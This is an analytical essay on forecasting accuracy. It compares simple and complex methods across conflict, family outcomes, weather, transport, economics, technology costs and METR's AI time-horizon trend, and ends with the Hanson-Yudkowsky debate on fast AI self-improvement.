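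A forecast of zero deaths doesn't help an aid agency, which needs to know about even a 1 percent chance of many deaths. So the next contest asked for a range of possible death tolls with their probabilities. Thirteen teams submitted 24 entries, most before the forecast period of July 2024 to June 2025 began. One entry used only each country's own recent death counts. This method can do well because wars tend to continue and to recur in the same places, but it cannot predict a new war in a country that has been at peace.

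Vesco and colleagues think that complex models may be the best single models for this task, and that an average of many models is more accurate than a typical individual model. They also expect accuracy to have a limit, but the first contest was too short to find it. The contest covered six months, and the war that broke out in Ethiopia's Tigray region in November 2020 strongly affected the scores.

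### Children and families

Predictions about individuals have no natural "no change" forecast when the outcome is new, such as a teenager's school grades, but researchers can still use a formula with very few variables. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reports a contest to predict six outcomes for American families when the child was fifteen: the child's grades and perseverance, whether the family had been evicted, how much material hardship it had suffered, and whether the child's main carer had been laid off or had taken part in job training.

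The teams had 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, collected between the child's birth and age nine. They were also given six outcomes for half of the families and had to predict them for the rest. None of the 160 teams predicted accurately. The best entries had an R² of about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Their RMSE was about 11 percent lower than that of guessing the average for the first two outcomes, and about 2.5 percent lower for the other four.

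The simple benchmark was a regression with four variables that an expert had chosen. Three described the mother when the child was born: her race or ethnicity, her education and whether she was married. The fourth was the same outcome, or a similar measure, at age nine. The best entries were only slightly more accurate than this regression, and many were less accurate.

The teams used very different methods but made similar predictions. Even the two most different entries were closer to each other than the best entry was to the truth. Averaging the entries therefore improved the predictions only a little. All the teams tended to mispredict the same families, mostly those with unusual outcomes, such as a child with exceptionally low grades.

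Cantrell and colleagues extended the comparison to 484 outcomes from the same survey. They compared a machine-learning procedure with an even simpler formula, which used only the variable that a computer picked as most closely related to each outcome. The machine-learning procedure had a median R² of 0.03, and for 31 percent of outcomes it did no better than guessing the average. The one-variable formula also beat it for 31 percent of outcomes.

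Even the easier outcomes rarely gave machine learning much of an advantage:

| Outcome at age fifteen | R², machine learning | R², one variable |
|---|---|---|
| Biological parents married to each other | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Teenager's body mass index | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Teenager's weight for age | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Household income | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Main carer has ever smoked regularly | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| Main carer's other children in the household | 0.47 | 0.29 |

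These figures come from half of the sample. Cantrell and colleagues have kept the other half for a final check, so the numbers may still change somewhat.

Salganik and colleagues contrast these weak predictions with the more than 750 journal articles that used the survey data. Researchers may understand children's lives less well than they think, or prediction may be the wrong test of understanding. Ten uncorrelated causes that each correlate 0.1 with school grades together explain only 10 percent of the variance. Ten articles could each describe one of those causes correctly, and a formula with all ten would still predict a particular child's grades badly.

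### Chance or missing data

These outcomes may be inherently hard to predict because they depend on accidents and on decisions nobody has made yet. Or the data may leave out what matters, such as a mother's plans or a general's orders. The contests provide stronger evidence against a third explanation, bad technique, than for choosing between the first two. 160 teams using different methods all mispredicted the same families, so a better method for the same data is unlikely to help much.

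A successful forecast can show that earlier failures were avoidable, as the Good Judgment Project's forecasts did for political questions. We can't conclude from failed forecasts that success is impossible, because somebody may later collect better data. Still, several tests would help to distinguish avoidable failures from unavoidable ones.

The easiest change to test is adding more people. Cantrell and colleagues had only 2,121 families for thousands of variables, so their estimates could have large errors. If accuracy kept rising with sample size, the limit would lie in the data. They cite research on larger datasets in which accuracy rises, but by less and less.

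Another test is to measure the outcome better. If half of the variance in a survey answer is temporary noise, even a perfect forecaster cannot get an R² above 0.5. Averaging 11 such answers, as the survey's scale of material hardship does, raises the limit to 0.92. Such scales were more predictable than other outcomes, with a median R² of 0.06 compared with 0.02. But 0.06 is still very low, so noise in single answers can't be the main problem.

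Trying new kinds of variables is a more direct way to test whether something is missing. In a 2026 study of births and adoptions that Cantrell and colleagues describe, a small survey gave better predictions than government records on far more people, largely because the survey measured whether people intended to have children, an important variable that the records lacked. Births were still difficult to predict, which leaves room for both explanations.

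Forecasting over a shorter period would test how much unforeseeable events matter. In six years, a family may go through a divorce, an illness or a move that nobody could have foreseen when the child was nine. If the same variables predicted grades much better six months ahead than six years ahead, events in between would be the likely reason for the poor long-range forecasts. If they predicted grades poorly over both periods, missing variables would be a better explanation.

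## Where theory and complex models forecast better

Green and Armstrong (2015), in *Simple versus complex forecasting*, make the broadest claim for simple methods. They found 32 papers with 97 comparisons of simple and complex methods, and the simple method was more accurate or about as accurate in 81 of the comparisons. In the 25 papers that gave figures, the complex methods' errors were 27 percent larger on average. The difference was between 24 and 28 percent for each type of forecast, whether from judgement, extrapolation, causal models or combinations. They conclude that forecasters should always use procedures that their clients can understand.

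That conclusion depends on an unusual definition. Green and Armstrong call a procedure simple if the people who use its forecasts can understand it, however many variables it has. An election forecast that adds up 27 variables with equal weights counts as simple, and so does Rule-Based Forecasting, a program with 99 rules that Armstrong helped to design. Green and Armstrong offer a questionnaire that asks users what they understand, but for the review they rated the methods' simplicity themselves.

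Green and Armstrong admit that the ratings in their review are crude and that their search wasn't comprehensive. The researchers who wrote one paper on neural networks disputed how the review had interpreted their results. Green and Armstrong also asked colleagues for contrary evidence, but added few of the suggested studies because most equated complexity with the number of variables.

The 27 percent also comes partly from comparing simple methods with the average complex one. If a simple method has an error of 10 and three complex methods have errors of 8, 12 and 16, the average complex error is 20 percent higher than the simple method's, although the best is 20 percent lower. This comparison is useful to a client who can't tell good complex methods from bad ones, but it doesn't show that complexity itself harms accuracy.

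The review mostly covers studies of business, economics and elections, and it came out before machine learning methods won the M5 competition. In the same journal issue, *Is there a golden rule?* (2015), a commentary on a companion article, argued that no extrapolation method suits every problem. Weather forecasting, which the review doesn't discuss, is the clearest counterexample to the review's conclusions.

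### How physics overtook persistence

The two naive weather forecasts, persistence and climatology, get worse in predictable ways. Let r be the correlation between today's departure from the normal temperature and the departure some days later. If we measure squared errors in units of the temperature's usual variance around its normal value, the average errors are

persistence: 2 × (1 − r)

climatology: 1

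best mix of the two: 1 − r²

Suppose r is 0.7 after one day and 0.34 after three. Persistence has an error of 0.60 after one day and 1.32 after three, by which time climatology is better. Even the best mix of the two has an error of 0.88 after three days, only 12 percent below climatology's. Past temperatures in one town contain little information about a cold front 1,500 kilometres away, but a physical model can include the front and calculate when it will arrive.

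Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet (2015), in *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction*, explain how weather models work. The forecasting centre first estimates the current state of the atmosphere by correcting its last short-range forecast with new observations. It then applies equations for the motion, mass, heat and pressure of the air at about half a billion grid points, in small time steps. It uses approximate formulas for clouds and other processes too small for the grid. The centre also runs the model many times from slightly different starting conditions. If half of the runs produce rain in Leeds on Friday, the chance of rain there is roughly 50 percent.

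Scientists made the first computer weather forecasts in 1950, for days that had already passed, and the first real-time ones in 1954. According to ThatsMaths' *Weather Forecasts get Better and Better* (2020), forecasts for more than a day ahead were still of doubtful use around 1970. Since then, physical models have gained about one day of useful range per decade, so a one-week forecast in 2020 was about as good as a three-day forecast in 1980.

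This was possible partly because the main equations come from physics. Meteorologists didn't have to estimate them from a few decades of weather data, the way economists have to estimate the slope of the Phillips curve. Publishing a forecast also doesn't change the weather.

Good measurements mattered as much to weather forecasting as good equations. Forecasts for the Southern Hemisphere, which has fewer ground stations, used to be clearly worse than those for the Northern Hemisphere. The gap nearly closed after 1999, once forecasters had learned to make better use of satellite data. Researchers traced a bad six-day forecast for Europe in February 2014 to the tropical Pacific, where there were few wind observations. When they reran the forecast while holding that region close to its actual weather, the error over Europe fell by about half.

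Forecasters at a centre that checks its forecasts every day also learn quickly from their mistakes. They get about 3,650 results for each place in a decade, while an economist who forecasts five-year stock returns gets two that don't overlap.

Even so, small errors in the starting conditions grow until the forecast is no longer useful. Bauer and colleagues estimate that high-impact weather can be predicted at most one to two weeks ahead. Forecasts for a month or a season can predict only broad patterns, and at that range climatology is again hard to beat for the weather on a particular day.

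### Learned models and record heat

Neural networks can now forecast the weather as well as or better than physical models, on average. They learn how the atmosphere changes by training on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather. Training usually covers the years 1979 to 2017, or about 57,000 global snapshots at four a day. A trained network can produce a forecast in minutes on a single chip. These networks contain no equations of motion, but they still depend on physical models. A physical model helped to produce ERA5, and most of the networks need a physical model's estimate of current weather to start a forecast.

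A neural network may fail when the weather goes beyond anything in its training data. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested this on values more extreme than any from 1979 to 2017 for the same place and month. Their grid had 162,751 such heat records in 2020. They compared three networks with HRES, the high-resolution physical forecast of the European weather centre ECMWF. Most of the networks were more accurate than HRES over all days, but HRES did better on record heat, cold and wind at nearly every forecast range. The networks' forecasts fell further short the more a record exceeded the old one, as if the highest value in the training data loosely capped them.

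However, scoring forecasts only on record days favours a model that predicts too many records. Suppose the old record is 40 degrees, and the conditions give a 20 percent chance of 42 degrees and an 80 percent chance of 36. A network trained to minimise squared error should forecast the average, 37.2 degrees, which is below the record even though its odds are right. On record days, a forecaster who always says 42 has no error, while the network has a squared error of 23. Over all days, the forecaster's average squared error is 28.8 and the network's is 5.8.

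Zhang and colleagues knew about this problem, and HRES also did better in some of their tests that counted false alarms. But a second study, which Zhang co-wrote, makes the result look less decisive. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, compared HRES with three networks on records in 2022. These are the results for heat:

| Model | Records missed | Record forecasts that were false alarms | Records forecast per actual record |
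|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physical) | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 |

HRES scored better than the networks when the score covered only records that occurred. The networks scored better at longer ranges when the score included false alarms, but that score penalises a false alarm three times as heavily as a comparable miss. After a statistical correction for forecasting records too often or too rarely, the four models' forecasts were about equally informative about extremes, with Pangu-Weather somewhat behind. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) uses a similar correction and finds that two networks, GraphCast and FuXi, were the most informative in most settings.

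It is fairer to compare the two kinds of model on probability forecasts. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, compared ECMWF's 50 physical runs with two neural networks that each produce many possible forecasts. For heat records three days ahead, the better network, Google's WeatherNext 2, had a Brier score 24 percent lower than the physical model's. Between 39 and 45 percent of the records were hotter than every physical run, while 9 to 17 percent were hotter than every WeatherNext 2 forecast.

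A simple formula that adjusts the average and spread of the 50 runs removed much of the physical model's disadvantage. It uses six numbers fitted to past forecasts for each place and forecast range. With this correction, the physical forecasts entirely missed 9 to 16 percent of records, but their Brier score improved by only 14 percent.

The networks' advantage became inconsistent when Wessel and colleagues checked the forecasts against ERA5 instead of ECMWF's own estimate of the weather. The two datasets often disagree about where a record occurred. The networks again did better when the forecasts were checked against measurements from 5,778 weather stations. WeatherNext 2's Brier score for records was 10 percent better at three days and 19 percent better at three and a half days.

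There is now little reason to think that physical models forecast heat records better than neural networks do. But the probability test covers only temperature in 2022, and it is still unclear whether networks can predict unprecedented cyclones and rainfall. A local record isn't always outside what a network has learned, because its training data may include similar weather elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues mention this as a possible reason why GraphCast predicted Dubai's unprecedented rain of 2024 well.

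### When somebody changes the rules

Economists have a different reason to want theory. In 1976, Robert Lucas argued that a pattern in past data may disappear when the government changes its policy, because people change their behaviour in response. This is known as the Lucas critique.

Suppose that

unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

Suppose a central bank has aimed for 2 percent inflation for years, and everyone expects 2 percent. Inflation varies by chance, and a researcher finds that each extra point of inflation goes with half a point less unemployment. The bank concludes that raising inflation to 6 percent permanently would cut unemployment from 6 percent to 4. But once people expect 6 percent inflation, unemployment returns to 6 percent. Forecasts based on the researcher's pattern would have stayed accurate if the bank had not acted on it.

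Predicting the effects of an untried policy therefore requires some account of why people behave as they do. Lucas's argument doesn't guarantee that a particular account is right, and a theory will fail too if the quantities it treats as fixed change with policy.

### A railway that hadn't opened

A new railway has no past passenger numbers to extrapolate. In the early 1970s, planners in San Francisco had to forecast how many people would use BART, an electric railway then under construction. Their usual tool, the gravity model, predicts more trips between districts that are large and close together, but it had no good way to include a new kind of transport.

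In ACCESS Magazine (2002), the economist Daniel McFadden describes how he modelled individual commuters instead. Each way of travelling gets a score V, a weighted sum of features such as its cost, travel time and waiting time. In the simplest version, the chance that a commuter chooses option j is

e^V(j) / (sum of e^V over all the options)

If driving scores 1 and the bus scores 0, 73 percent of such commuters drive and 27 percent take the bus. Forecasters can use their choices between cars and buses to estimate how much they dislike waiting or paying, then use those estimates to score a train that nobody has taken. If the train scores −0.5, the formula predicts that 14 percent will take it, 63 percent will drive and 23 percent will take the bus. The formula assumes that the train attracts the same fraction of drivers as of bus passengers, which is questionable because a train is more like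 a bus than like a car.

McFadden's team surveyed commuters before BART opened and interviewed the same people again in 1975. The official forecast was that BART would carry about 15 percent of trips to work.

| Way to work | McFadden's forecast | Actual, 1975 | Error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 6.3% | 6.2% | +0.1 |
| Bus | 14.9% | 12.2% | +2.7 |
| Carpool | 22.9% | 21.7% | +1.2 |
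| Driving alone | 55.8% | 59.9% | −4.1 |

The forecast for BART was almost exact, but the errors for buses and for driving alone suggest that this was partly luck. McFadden says the team was partly right for the wrong reasons, because it had overestimated how far people would walk to public transport. The official forecast was also a weak benchmark. He describes it as a loose use of the gravity model with some boosterism added.

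Other transport forecasts have done much worse. *Empirical Accuracy of Travel Forecasts* reports that most reviews of past projects have found large, usually optimistic errors and no improvement over time. A planner without a reliable model could at least check a forecast against what happened when similar cities opened railways.

### Predicting an experiment

Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin published a stricter test in 2006. In the late 1990s, the Mexican government's PROGRESA programme began paying poor rural families to keep their children in school. Randomly chosen villages got the payments earlier than others, so researchers could measure the effect directly. Todd and Wolpin fitted a model of family decisions using only data from families that weren't receiving the payments, then used it to predict the payments' effect.

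A simplified version of their problem shows how this is possible. Suppose a family earns 500 pesos and its child could earn another 100 by working. With a payment of 30 for attending school, the family would have 600 pesos if the child works and 530 if the child studies. Another family, with no payment, earns 530 and has a child who could earn 70, so it faces the same choice between 600 and 530. If the two families are otherwise alike, the second family's behaviour predicts how the first will respond to the payment.

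The reasoning holds only if families treat a school payment like any other money and villages with low child wages don't differ in some other important way, such as having better schools. Todd and Wolpin's full model was much more elaborate and followed decisions about schooling, work and births over many years.

The model's predictions broadly matched the experiment's results. This is good evidence for the model, though weaker than a forecast made in advance, because other researchers had already reported results from the experiment. Todd and Wolpin then used the model to compare payment schedules that Mexico hadn't tried. They found that shifting payments toward higher grades should raise schooling more for about the same money. The experiment alone couldn't have shown this because it tested only one schedule.

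### Why these models succeeded

To forecast well, a causal model needs stable relationships between causes and effects as well as good data on the causes. Meese and Rogoff gave their exchange-rate models the actual future values of money supplies and interest rates, and the models still lost to the random walk. Weather models have accurate inputs too, but their equations also stay the same from one decade to the next. McFadden needed less stability, only that commuters' dislike of waiting and paying stay about the same for the two years between his surveys.

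A forecaster who doesn't know the laws can sometimes learn them from enough data, as neural networks do with the weather and the M5 winners did with Walmart's sales. This works only if the patterns last, and many patterns in share prices don't.

For an untried policy or a new railway, the choice is often between a theory and a guess. Even a quite inaccurate theory can then be worth using, but its users have no record of past errors to show how far to trust it. When past data exist, a theory too weak to forecast on its own can still improve a statistical model by ruling out implausible results, as Campbell and Thompson's sign restrictions did for forecasts of stock returns.

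## Extrapolating trends in AI capability

Many forecasters of AI capability extend a measured trend because they have nothing like the equations of motion used to forecast the weather. Researchers have tested this method on the past costs of dozens of other technologies, including transistors and beer.

### Moore's law and Wright's law

Gordon Moore, later the head of Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. The general version of Moore's law is that a technology's cost falls by the same percentage every year:

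cost after t years = starting cost × e^(−mt)

Theodore Wright proposed a different rule in 1936, based on aircraft. Under Wright's law, cost falls by the same percentage each time cumulative production doubles:

cost = constant × (cumulative production)^(−w)

The difference matters for policy, because a government can make solar panels cheaper by buying more of them if Wright is correct, but not if costs depend only on time.

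Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six proposed laws of technological progress out of sample on 62 technologies with 10 to 39 years of data. Wright's law made the most accurate forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. A formula that combined the two fitted past data well but forecast so badly that they dropped it from the comparison.

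The near-tie arises because the two laws give the same forecast when production grows exponentially, as Devendra Sahal had suggested earlier. For example, if cumulative production doubles every two years and each doubling cuts the cost by 20 percent, the cost also falls by 20 percent every two years. Nagy and colleagues found that production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case, which makes it hard to tell from these data whether time or experience lowers costs.

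Wright's law had the advantage of using actual later production figures, just as Meese and Rogoff's exchange-rate models used the actual later values of their inputs. Even so, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found it only slightly more accurate than Moore's law. Their forecasts usually missed in the same direction and by similar amounts.

### How the error grows

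Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, restated Moore's law as a random walk with drift in the logarithm of cost, and estimated the drift from the last m yearly changes. Its forecasts were more accurate on average than those made by extending a fitted line, especially over short periods.

Suppose each year's change equals the true drift plus an independent shock with variance K². The expected squared error of a forecast τ years ahead is then

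K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from the shocks that accumulate after the forecast is made. The second comes from estimating the drift from only m past changes, and it grows with the square of τ because a wrong growth rate adds the same error every year. The two terms are equal when τ equals m, so in a five-year forecast based on five past annual changes, error in the estimated trend contributes as much to the expected squared error as new shocks do. If K also has to be estimated, the expected squared error in units of the estimated K² is larger by a factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3).

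Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies, using five past changes to forecast up to 20 years ahead. The squared errors grew with τ much as predicted but were about twice as large. This is probably because shocks are correlated, so a year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another. Once the formula allowed for this correlation, the predicted errors matched the observed ones well. Forecasts also improved as m rose from 4 to 16, which suggests that most of the trends were fairly stable.

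However, the sample favoured trend extrapolation. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and removed 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole record, including nuclear electricity. A forecaster working partway through that period could not have known which ones to remove. The results show how well the method works for technologies that keep improving, but whether AI will keep improving at its recent pace is part of what forecasters are trying to predict.

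### METR's time horizon

AI capability has no natural unit like dollars per watt. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, measures it by how long tasks take skilled people. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning, which take people from one second to 30 hours. For most tasks, they timed people and took the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. AI models then attempted each task about eight times.

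For each model, Kwa and colleagues fitted the curve

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the task's length for a person and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The chance is one half when t equals h, so h is the model's 50 percent time horizon. Suppose h is 60 minutes and β is 1. The model then succeeds at 80 percent of 15-minute tasks and 20 percent of four-hour tasks. Its 80 percent horizon is 15 minutes, a quarter of its 50 percent horizon. For the real models, the 80 percent horizon was four to six times shorter.

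A one-hour horizon refers to work that would take a person new to the project an hour. One of the paper's lead researchers stresses in a post for METR (2026) that it doesn't mean a model can work alone for an hour. On tasks from METR's own code, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. A task that takes a contractor two hours might therefore take a maintainer between 7 and 24 minutes.

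The horizon grew from 2 seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for its o3 in 2025. Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against each model's release date. The slope implies that the horizon doubled every 207 days, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. Extending the line gives a horizon of 167 hours, about a month of work, in mid-2029.

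METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that an exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line in hours or a hyperbola. METR also considered an S-shaped curve, which starts out exponential and then levels off, but rejected it because growth had shown no sign of slowing. But it is almost impossible to tell from the early part of such a curve where it will flatten, so the exponential's good fit is weak evidence that exponential growth will continue.

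### From February 2025 to February 2026

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, had a horizon of 60 minutes in METR's later estimates. Claude Opus 4.6 came out 346 days later with a horizon of about 12 hours. The table extrapolates from 60 minutes to that later release date at different growth rates. Errors are in doublings, so an error of 1 means the forecast was half or twice the actual figure.

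| Growth rate | Models used to fit it | Forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | none | 1 hour | 3.6 too low |
| Doubling every 207 days | 2019–2025 | 3.2 hours | 1.9 too low |
| Doubling every 143 days | 2024 | 5.4 hours | 1.2 too low |
| Doubling every 131 days | since 2023 | 6.2 hours | 0.9 too low |
| Doubling every 89 days | since 2024 | 14.8 hours | 0.3 too high |

The 89-day rate was not available in February 2025, although it looks excellent in hindsight. It comes from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, and is based partly on models released during the forecast year. The 131-day rate has the same problem. Of the short-window trends, only the 143-day rate rests entirely on models released before the forecast date, and its forecast was still too low by more than a factor of two. Kwa and colleagues had little confidence in a trend from 2024 and 2025 alone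 because it rested on seven models.

All the trend forecasts assume exponential growth from the same starting point, but the highest is more than four times the lowest, mostly because they use different windows of past data. Even the slowest trend was much more accurate than the no-change forecast, so the year's results are good evidence for extrapolating some kind of growth, but they don't do much to show which rate to use.

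The estimates also depended on the choice of tasks. For Time Horizon 1.1, METR expanded its suite to 228 tasks and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. The horizon of a GPT-4 version from November 2023 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes, while GPT-5's rose from 138 to 214 minutes. Partly as a result, the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 to 89 days. On SWE-bench Verified, a separate set of software problems, Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of about 70 days, probably because its annotators had underestimated how long the easiest problems take.

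METR then found a mistake in its curve-fitting. Correcting it lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20 percent and earlier models' by less, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). Before the correction in March 2026, the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 14.5 hours, almost exactly what the 89-day doubling time implies. A 20 percent cut is about a third of a doubling, or a month of progress at that rate, so the correction hardly affects the comparison with the slower trends.

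### Long windows and short ones

Farmer and Lafond's costs favoured long windows, while METR's data for 2025 favoured short ones, which work better after a structural break.

The error formula gives a rough idea of how large the errors would be. If the horizon's yearly growth varies randomly around its trend by half a doubling, a forecast one year ahead would typically miss by 0.54 doublings when the trend is estimated from six past changes, and by 0.61 when it is estimated from only two. The short window therefore adds little error, so long as growth is that steady. Using the wrong growth rate adds far more. The horizon doubles 1.8 times a year at the 207-day rate and 4.1 times at the 89-day rate, so a forecaster who picks the wrong one is off by a factor of five after a year.

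Past data can't show whether the recent fast growth in AI time horizons will last or is a temporary burst, because the data so far are the same either way. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that horizons now grow about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It expects growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, a method of training models by rewarding success, takes up a sizable share of computing budgets. That may be right, but it is a theory about causes, and a forecaster who uses it to decide how much past data to fit is no longer just extrapolating a trend.

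The two growth rates give very different dates for the milestones people care about. Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, the horizon reaches 167 hours in January 2027 if it doubles every 89 days, and in April 2028 if it doubles every 207 days.

### Beyond sixteen hours

Checking those dates will be difficult because METR is running out of hard tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the expanded task suite as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models could do almost all of the tasks. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. It had added no further models by October.

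Saturation makes a horizon imprecise because the estimate depends on where a model starts to fail. If the model fails at only a handful of tasks, one or two lucky runs can move the estimate by hours. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, already ran from 170 to 729 minutes. METR had timed people on only five of the suite's 31 tasks of eight hours or more, so the lengths of the other 26 are estimates.

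The middle of the scale also has few tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 fell between one and four hours, the range in which METR measured most of 2025's progress. The topics of those tasks were public, so a company could have raised its model's horizon by training on similar problems, perhaps unintentionally.

Equal steps on the time-horizon chart may not mean equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) used which AI models solved each task to estimate its difficulty for them, then compared that difficulty with how long the task takes people. Difficulty rises with length over most of the range, but it barely changes between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. Nobody knows whether difficulty would level off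 again or rise steeply for tasks of 50 or 100 hours.

METR's line may still be a good record of growing ability on software tasks, even where its labels in minutes are wrong. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's general ability on the tasks without converting it into hours. After rescaling, these estimates were almost identical to METR's published horizons, and closer to them than their own improved horizons were. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth.

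The trend may not carry over to ordinary work. Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on "messier" tasks, such as those without clear feedback, though performance improved at similar rates on messy and tidy tasks. Even the messier tasks had automatic scoring, which most real work lacks.

The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids some of these problems by not measuring capability in human time. Epoch AI, a research organisation, uses results from many benchmarks to estimate each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together. New benchmarks can replace saturated ones, so the index can keep rising after any one test reaches its ceiling. But its points are harder to interpret, as Nguyen and Fithian note, because a ten-point gain has no obvious meaning outside the index.

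The index provides a second check on whether progress sped up. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, with data to December 2025, reports that the best score rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90 percent faster than before. A later Epoch analysis, with data to September 2026, put the rate since September 2024 at 14 points a year. The faster pace seems to have lasted, but on this measure it hasn't increased further. The index agrees with METR's measure, but the two are only partly independent because they track many of the same models and rely heavily on tasks that a computer can score.

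### How people did

Forecasters who were free to use any method also underestimated AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports on 169 superforecasters and subject experts who made forecasts between June and October 2022. Of the 172 questions, 38 had known outcomes by mid-2025, according to the institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament*. Overall, the two groups were about equally accurate.

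Four of the resolved questions were about AI benchmarks. On average, superforecasters had given the actual results a probability of 9.7 percent, and experts 24.6 percent. The biggest surprise came in July 2025, when AI systems reached gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had put the chance of this at 2.3 percent and experts at 8.6 percent. All four results reflect the same rapid progress in language models, so the forecasting errors are closer to one large miss than to four independent ones.

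The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes its newer project, which repeatedly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public over three years. In 2026, the institute wrote that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. This is weaker evidence than a full set of scored questions would provide. Such questions are also hard to write. One asked panel members to predict how the panel itself would later judge events, and the institute had to correct its first report of the answers.

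People closer to the data may not forecast much better, or may never find out whether they did. In an informal poll, about a dozen METR staff gave an average probability of 68 percent that the 50 percent horizon would pass 16 hours by the end of 2026, and 29 percent that it would pass 32 hours. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5.3 hours in November 2025. Doubling every 207 days from there would give about 20 hours by the end of 2026, and doubling every 89 days would give about 120. The staff's answers are much closer to the slower trend. But they also saw a substantial chance that METR would no longer report a comparable number, and METR cannot now measure reliably in the range where the two trends differ.

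No published study seems to score a plain trend line against these forecasters on the same questions. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) fits METR's trend to earlier models and compares it with later ones, but does not compare its accuracy with that of human forecasters. A fair comparison would record the trend's forecast on the day each question opened, using only the scores available then. It would also have to set in advance the period used to fit the trend, since a researcher who chose it afterwards could pick one that made the forecast wrong by a factor of nearly four, as the 207-day rate was in 2025, or almost exactly right.

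## Theoretical arguments about AI set against trends

Extending a trend line assumes that whatever produced the trend will keep working the same way. That assumption might fail for AI because, as the mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965, a machine that could design better machines would speed up its own improvement. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated this idea in 2008, in blog posts that make up most of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). They disagreed most about whether a single hand-written AI might suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1 percent and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10 percent.

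### Growth curves against causes

Hanson extrapolated from the history of growth to forecast a radical change in the economy. Growth has been fairly steady, he says, apart from about four jumps to a faster rate, which came with animal brains some 600 million years ago, humans 2 million years ago, farming 10,000 years ago and industry 200 years ago. If the pattern holds, another jump should come within about a century and take a few years at most, after which the economy would double every week to month.

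Hanson doubted that one small team could bring about such a jump alone. His test case was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, whose team built computer tools in the 1960s to help it build better tools. In 1968, the team showed video conferencing and hypertext to a thousand computer professionals. A few years later it had lost most of its funding, and it never displaced anyone. Hanson argued that this was because good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

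Yudkowsky thought that curves like Hanson's leave out what causes the trends. Moore's law has held for decades, but human engineers designed the chips, and they all think at about the same speed. If minds running a million times faster replaced them, chips ought to improve faster than the past trend implies. This resembles the Lucas critique in economics, the argument that relationships found in past data can fail when a policy change alters how people behave.

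He didn't think reasoning from causes is always better. For something like a software schedule, where planners are reliably too optimistic, he would use the record of similar projects. For something new, he would trust only loose conclusions, and only where the arguments strongly favor one side. For example, he would say that progress should speed up, but not that its doubling time should halve. He also couldn't think of a past case in which reasoning from causes had contradicted extrapolation, so he had no record to show which to trust.

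Hanson replied that thousands of researchers had tested the concepts of growth economics over decades, while Yudkowsky had mostly worked out his own. That is a fair point about the concepts, but it gives little support to a pattern based on four jumps. Hanson put the chance that the pattern would not continue at between a quarter and a half.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a 2013 report reprinted in the same book, Yudkowsky reduced the dispute to the returns on reinvested intelligence, meaning whether a machine that uses its added intelligence to improve itself gains more or less the next time. He argued that returns need not fall steeply, because human evolution from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as the step before it. But evolution is a very different process from software research, and in industries from farming to semiconductors, steady progress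 has required ever more researchers.

Both men also expected advanced AI to come from either hand-written programs or software copies of a human brain, but today's language models are neither.

### Which past cases count

A forecaster who relies on past cases must first choose which ones, a difficulty known as the reference-class problem. AI could belong with electricity and other technologies that took decades to spread, with Hanson's four jumps, or with software projects that finished late. Each group gives a different forecast, and there is no statistical test for which is right.

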